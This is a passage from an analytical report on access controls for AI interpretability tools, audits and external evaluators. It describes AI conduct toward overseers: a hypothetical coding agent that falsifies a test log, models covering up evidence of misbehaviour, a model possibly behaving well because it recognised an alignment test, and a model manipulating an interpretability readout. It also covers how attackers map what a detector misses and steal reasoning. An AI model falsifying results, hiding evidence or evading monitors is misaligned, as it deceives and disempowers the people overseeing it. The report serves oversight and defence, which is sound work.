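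Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, similarly accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot did obtain full reasoning traces. These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, although OpenAI also raises the safety concern that a model trained on extracted reasoning may gain the original's dangerous abilities without the safeguards on its answers.

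Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to prevent distillation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used only the answers and short reasoning summaries that GPT-5.4 mini normally shows its users. They collected these for 10,000 questions, at a cost of about $173. A separate model then wrote detailed reasoning to fit each answer, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the results. It scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

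That comparison makes the method look better than it was. Qwen had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so training on answers alone made it worse, and reconstructed reasoning improved on the original model by only 4.8 points. An attacker could also have trained Qwen on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, an open model whose chain of thought anyone can read. The researchers' results allow a comparison with that option:

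| Training given to Qwen | MATH500 | JEEBench (science and maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Reconstructed reasoning was better than R1's on one test, equal on another and worse on the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak coding results to differences in style and format. They expect reconstruction to help most when the target is much stronger than any model the attacker already has. A test that replaced R1 with a much weaker model supports this: Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with reconstructed reasoning and 19.7% with the weaker model's own reasoning.

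Reconstructed reasoning can train a student model well even if it doesn't match the target model's actual reasoning. In some tests with R1 as the target, a student trained on reconstructed reasoning did slightly better than one trained on R1's genuine reasoning, possibly because the reconstruction left out the dead ends. *TraceForge* (2026) goes further and generates reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. If such methods keep improving, stealing the genuine reasoning will give a rival less of an advantage, and hiding it will do less to protect the developer.

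Interpretability readouts would probably be worse training material than either kind of reasoning. Even a large collection of NLA descriptions would lack the steps from question to answer that a chain of thought lays out. A rival might get more from the activations themselves, but would need a way to use them in a model with a different design.

### Learning what a detector notices

An attacker who can see how a detector responds to different requests can learn what it detects and what it misses. This resembles training a model against a monitor, except that the attacker changes the requests and the model stays the same. In both cases, the detector's output shows which changes evade detection.

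More detailed readouts give outsiders more information. A yes-or-no alarm shows only which side of the threshold a request fell on, while a score also shows how close it was. A readout in words might give the reason, such as the feature of the request that made the model suspicious. Even a service that shows no readouts reveals something when it refuses a request or bans an account, so a developer who acts on the alarms can reduce this feedback but can't remove it entirely.

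Distillation campaigns provide some evidence that attackers look for this kind of feedback. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that three US agencies published an advisory on September 8, 2026, accusing six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies documented attempts to find out whether providers had altered their models' behaviour to hinder extraction. These attackers were studying providers' defences through the models' ordinary output, and access to a detector's scores would have made that easier.

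Secrecy has a drawback here too, because outside researchers need much the same feedback to find a detector's weaknesses before an attacker does.

### A model that influences its readers

The attacker could also be the model itself. Some writers on AI risk argue that an interpretability tool gives a model a way to influence the people who study it. A capable enough model that had information about the tool might be able to shape its activations so that the readout misled or persuaded the investigator.

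In the most extreme version of this argument, a superintelligent model's activations could exploit a flaw in the tool's software and take control of it, without the model needing to persuade anyone. Researchers have done something comparable by making a DNA strand that carried malicious code for the computer that sequenced it. The argument's proponents conclude that no tool is safe to use on a misaligned superintelligence, so developers must align a model before it becomes that capable.

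One reply is that a fixed automatic response needs no human reader. For example, a developer could set up a system that cuts the power when a probe detects a particular plan. The model would have nobody to persuade, and the link between the probe and the switch could be simple enough to secure much more thoroughly than the model. A superintelligence might make sure the probe never detected the plan, but then the probe would only have failed to help, which is less bad than giving the model a new way to do harm. Others point out that much less capable systems could already be dangerous, and the tools might still work on those.

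Current models have shown only small parts of the ability this argument assumes. In experiments, Claude did arithmetic while copying a sentence, and Qwen represented a concept on request. These results suggest that a model can influence which words a lens returns, at least when asked to. Making an NLA write a persuasive paragraph would be much harder, because a separate model chooses the words. Shorter readouts also leave less room for manipulation. A few words could raise a false alarm and waste an investigator's time, but a model would find it harder to fit an argument into them than into 500 words of prose.

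A fixed response also has drawbacks. If misaligned reasoning is rare, most alarms will be false. A commercial service could not shut down for every alarm, although a developer might accept shutdowns during a few high-risk tests. The response also works only for plans that somebody has thought to look for.

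## Restricting who can use the tools and see their output

A developer can publish some parts of an interpretability tool and restrict others. It can separately control access to the method, the trained reader, the activations, the readout and the alarm.

The method is the general technique, such as the formula for the Jacobian lens. Anyone can use a published method, but they can't read a particular model without its activations. The trained reader is the probe, lens, NLA or activation oracle built for one model. The alarm is a notice, with no further detail, that something in a readout crossed a threshold.

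Some tools trained to read activations are riskier to release than others. An outsider can do little with a probe without access to the model's activations. An NLA is built from copies of the model under study, so releasing one for a closed model would give away something close to the model itself.

### Who needs access to what

There is no agreed standard for who should have each kind of access. The allocation below is one reasonable answer, based on what each party would use its access for and what that access could expose.

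| Party | Method | Trained reader | Activations | Readout | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Yes, to build tools and know their flaws | Yes, to run it | Only staff who build tools, because activations can reveal whole conversations | Only for conversations they are investigating | Yes, to respond quickly |
| Outside auditor | Yes, to judge whether it is sound | On the developer's computers, to measure its errors | On the developer's computers, to try other tools | Yes, including some conversations with no alarm, to look for misses | Yes, with a record of how staff responded |
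| Business customer | Yes, to judge the developer's claims | No, because testing it could show how to avoid it | No, because they could expose the developer's secrets | A checked summary of any incident in its own account | Yes, if its own agent caused it |
| User | Yes, to know what a company could infer | No, because an attacker can open an account too | No, for the same reason | A checked summary if the company acts on it, so that the user can object | Yes, if it affects the user's account or data |
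| Public | Yes, so that researchers can test it | For open models only, to save researchers the cost of training one | For open models only, where anyone can compute them | Examples without real users' data, to show how the tool fails | Totals and error rates, to compare developers |
| Monitored model | No, though published papers may reach its training data | No, because it could search for ways around it | No stored copies, because it could study what the reader detects | No, because it could learn what staff notice | Only that the system blocked an action, so that it can stop safely |

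A person should check any summary that goes to a customer or user, because an NLA can invent details and a false claim about an employee could do real harm. In the European Union, a user may have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and that data could include a readout.

The entries for the monitored model matter because developers let models work as agents on the developers' internal systems, where a model could open or alter monitoring records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that developers should treat tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

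### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to return an alarm instead of a text description. But when misalignment is rare, staff who see only alarms can't tell the few real ones from the many false ones. One compromise is to run an automated check on the description inside a closed system and pass on only a category, such as "possible false report to the user". Staff then depend on the check being right, and they can open the full description only for cases it confirms.

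Redaction lets staff read the text with the sensitive parts replaced. Software is fairly good at finding secrets with a recognisable format, such as access keys, but much worse at finding details such as a medical diagnosis. Redaction can remove evidence, though using the same placeholder for an item throughout a file lets a reader trace that item.

Query limits make it harder for an outsider to map what a detector flags, but they work poorly against anyone with many accounts. In the distillation campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, users sent about four requests each over two days, so a daily limit per account would have had very little effect.

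The same query limits can leave an auditor unable to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on n randomly chosen harmless conversations, an auditor can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. An auditor with 1,000 queries can therefore show only that the rate is below 0.3%, which allows 3,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. In the earlier example of rare misalignment, the rate had to be as low as 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is below that level would take about 33,000 queries without a false alarm. A developer would have to give auditors a much higher limit than customers and rely on other safeguards to prevent abuse.

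An access log records who opened which readout, when and for what stated reason. If somebody reads the log, it can deter people with permission from misusing readouts and help investigators afterwards, though it doesn't prevent misuse. The log should refer to each readout without including its text, which would create another copy to protect.

Every organisation that receives readouts is another target, so an auditor needs similar controls on its own systems. METR (2026) describes automated requests to confirm new logins, escalation of security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, periodic reviews of who has access, and security audits at least once a year. Attackers still stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure. According to METR, the key was for public models and the attackers probably reached nothing sensitive.

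Short retention limits how much a thief can take at once. Suppose a company makes 10,000 readouts a day. It has 300,000 to lose if it keeps them for 30 days, and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. However, an investigator may need a readout after the company has deleted it. The company can make a new one if it still has the conversation, the model and the reader. This works well for the Jacobian lens, which gives essentially the same list each time, but less well for an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the verbalizer choose its words partly at random, so a second description will differ from the one that staff acted on. A company that bans a user because of an NLA description should therefore keep that description until the user has had time to appeal.

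Keeping readouts out of training data protects the tools, because a model trained on readouts may learn to hide what they show. A developer can put a unique marker in every file of readouts and search new training data for it. This takes little work, but it misses text copied without the marker and doesn't cover examples that researchers publish. The developer can still train the reading tool on old readouts to make it more accurate, as long as those readouts don't reach the model it monitors.

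### Protecting stored reasoning

The August 2026 findings on hidden reasoning depended on the companies' servers accepting an encrypted block of reasoning outside the conversation and account that had produced it. Panfilov and colleagues infer that the companies allowed this so that users could change models partway through a conversation and the companies could redirect a request to another model without discarding the existing reasoning. As of July 2026, no provider had described its encryption in detail.

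One remedy is to bind each block to a single user and conversation. The companies' encryption already attaches a check value to each block, which lets the server reject altered blocks. If the server also includes the account and conversation when it computes this value, the check will fail for any other account or conversation, and the server can refuse to decrypt the block.

Binding makes some ordinary uses harder. A programmer could no longer hand a session to a colleague with its reasoning intact, or copy a conversation to try two approaches, unless the company issued new blocks. If the company also bound blocks to one model, a user who changed models would lose the earlier reasoning. Binding also doesn't protect against a thief who has taken over the user's account, or against users who try to extract the reasoning from their own conversations to copy the model.

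The other remedy is to store the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the user's software only a reference number, so a published session log contains no reasoning to recover. But the provider must pay for the storage and protect one large collection from intruders and dishonest staff. Customers that require zero retention can't use this method. Server storage better protects people who publish their logs, while binding is better for people who worry about a breach at the provider. Neither remedy protects logs that are already public unless the provider also stops accepting the old blocks.

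### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a business uses a coding agent to update a customer database, and the agent's context contains the database password. The agent's tests fail, and it edits the test log to show that they passed. During the edit, a probe's score crosses the alarm threshold.

The probe sends an alarm with the conversation number, the time, the model version and the position of the high score, but no text. Inside the closed system, an automated check runs the Jacobian lens and an NLA on a few tokens around that position. Before anyone reads the results, software replaces the password with "PASSWORD-1" in both the transcript and the readouts. The software has the exact string from the customer's settings, so it can easily find full copies, although a description might still contain a fragment of the password.

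A member of the safety staff opens the redacted file, and the access log records this. The NLA description refers to making the results look clean for a reviewer. That is only a lead, so the investigator reruns the tests and compares the results with the model's log. The comparison shows that the model's log is false, whatever the model intended.

The investigator also has to find out whether the agent sent the password anywhere. The placeholder marks every place the password appears, including outgoing messages, so the investigator can check this without seeing the password. If the investigator needed to see the actual characters, for instance because the agent had sent an altered version, a second person would have to approve showing them.

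The company then tells the customer that the agent falsified a test log, and gives the evidence from the tests. It leaves out the NLA description, which could be wrong and could help someone work out what the detector notices. It advises the customer to change the password if anyone outside the customer's systems, including the developer's own staff, might have received it. Unlike a user whose diagnosis has leaked, the customer can protect itself this way even if the company fails to delete every copy.

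When the case closes, the company deletes the activations, the unredacted readouts and its working copies of the transcript. It must also delete backups and any copies that an auditor holds. The company keeps the alarm record, the redacted evidence and the decision, so that an auditor can later check how it handled the case. If the alarm had been false, the company could have deleted nearly everything at once, but it should still count the alarm and keep a redacted sample of such cases, because otherwise nobody could measure the false-alarm rate.

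### The case for wider access

An auditor with black-box access can send a model requests and see its outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and activations. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access lets an auditor attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and test it after further training. They also want auditors to see material from outside the model, such as training methods, data and the results of internal tests, because it shows them where to look.

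A test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, shows how an auditor who sees only a model's answers can be misled. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model still answered nearly every question correctly, which suggests that it was not underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Apollo could see the suspicion only because OpenAI had given it the model's written reasoning. If the model had not written the suspicion down, Apollo would have needed access to its activations to detect it.

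Outside reviewers have also disagreed with developers after seeing private material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public information, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Readers who had only the public report were in a worse position to judge the argument, though METR's conclusion doesn't mean the risk was high.

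Secrecy can also hide weak monitoring. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found others in Anthropic's monitoring in March. An attacker or a misaligned model could have found the same weaknesses before the developers knew to fix them.

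Such tests go faster when the tester can see why a monitor reached its decision. In 2025, OpenAI let AISI see its safety monitors' chains of thought so that AISI could find weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards more efficiently. This is much like giving an auditor readouts instead of alarms alone.

Public tools help researchers who have no agreement with a developer. Many academic groups can't easily afford to train an NLA, but anyone can download a finished one, as the researchers who studied taboo models did. Sharing a method with outsiders also led to Nanda's finding about Chinese phrases in Qwen, which Anthropic might not have made by studying Claude alone.

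### The case for narrower access

*Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, argues for a middle course between secrecy and open release. The developer keeps control of the system and lets others use it in limited ways, but not copy or modify it. For readouts, this would mean letting an auditor run approved tools on the developer's computers and take away the findings, but not the activations or raw text.

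*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that overly broad access can weaken a company's competitive position or let bad actors exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It argues for black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the outputs an auditor collects reflect how the system would behave in practice. Activations, by contrast, have to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a thorough audit, which is compatible with treating it as the minimum.

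*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. It suggests the highest level might suit models much more capable than earlier ones, cases where the release decision depends on the result, or audits with tools that can protect privacy. Varying access in this way seems more sensible than a single rule, because reading activations helps most when a missed problem would be most serious.

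Under controlled access, the developer supplies the model, the activations and the computers, so the auditor has to trust that the activations come from the model customers use. Black-box testing of a public model doesn't require this trust. The auditor can compare the model's answers with those of the public version, but matching answers don't prove that every internal computation matches. The developer could also watch what the auditor searches for and work out the findings in advance.

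Auditors need less access than developers sometimes fear. They can measure a probe's error rate without copying the probe, and confirm that a readout led to a real finding without publishing the readout. The strongest reason to withhold material is the privacy of users, who usually have no say in the audit. For most of an audit, a developer can protect them by using invented conversations, or real ones whose users have agreed. Withholding error rates, or evidence that a monitor missed something, is harder to justify because these reveal little about any user.

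### Models with open weights

None of these restrictions work for a model with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded it can build and run the tools without a query limit or an access log. A licence could forbid this, but the developer couldn't see violations on other people's computers or recall the copies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as having released the weights of their frontier models as of July 2025. Google and xAI had released the weights of less advanced models. A company that hosts a model with public weights can still protect what is not public, mainly users' conversations and any stored readouts. It can also restrict access to its own probe and threshold, but an outsider with the weights can build a similar probe and practise evading it.

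Open weights do help oversight, because independent researchers can check claims about a model's internals without needing permission. This is why developers of closed models often demonstrate their tools on open ones.

### What developers currently release

Anthropic has released code for both of its main tools. In May 2026, it released its NLA training code, NLAs already trained for several open models, and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. In July, it released code for the Jacobian lens and again worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration using open-weight models. Outsiders can study the methods, but they can't use these releases to read Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can supply.

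The main providers show the public at most a summary of their models' written reasoning, but some auditors see more. METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

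OpenAI attaches conditions to this access. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes non-disclosure agreements, security controls and, where needed, zero data retention. The contract excerpts it includes treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work an assessor produces by using them, as confidential. A readout from an unreleased model would presumably be covered, so the assessor would need OpenAI's written approval to publish it.

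Activations remain much harder for outsiders to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access to model internals was very limited and that outside access in general depended on developers' discretion.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in early October, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees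 watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 were more open than the Reuters account suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

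Anthropic's reasoning is close to the argument for structured access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Only METR has this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, receive less information and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

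The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but it is unclear how these exclusions apply to readouts. An NLA description of a real conversation can quote the customer, so it may count as customer data. An activation's length and layer number reveal part of the model's architecture. Under a strict interpretation, METR could see the conclusions Anthropic draws from its interpretability tools, but not enough of the tools' output to check those conclusions. A looser interpretation would let METR run the tools on test conversations, which contain no customer data.

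On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a lab that studies and evaluates AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may get model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developer.

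Of the agreements, Goodfire's most clearly covers activations, since its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the announced terms do not guarantee the public or the other assessors access to the readouts behind its findings.

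Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they give assessors much less than employee-level access, because they are brief and limit whom the assessors can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include security and intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms comes largely from the assessors themselves.

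Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. A similar rule would work well for readouts. An assessor could report that a readout suggested deception, that an independent test confirmed it, and that the readout's text was confidential.

Lack of time may limit evaluators as much as secrecy does. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and Mother Jones notes that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. NLA descriptions would add much more text, so an evaluator with full access to them might still read only a small sample.

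METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes the pilot with four companies, calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. A reader's comment on the report points to a footnote where METR acknowledged that a company could have left the process silently. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid disputes about access.

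### What European law requires

Legal rules could reduce that dependence. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations or readouts, though "other technical means" could cover them.

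Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the code asks companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A developer could argue that answers and a summary of the reasoning are appropriate, while an auditor looking for unverbalized reasoning could argue that access must include the activations.
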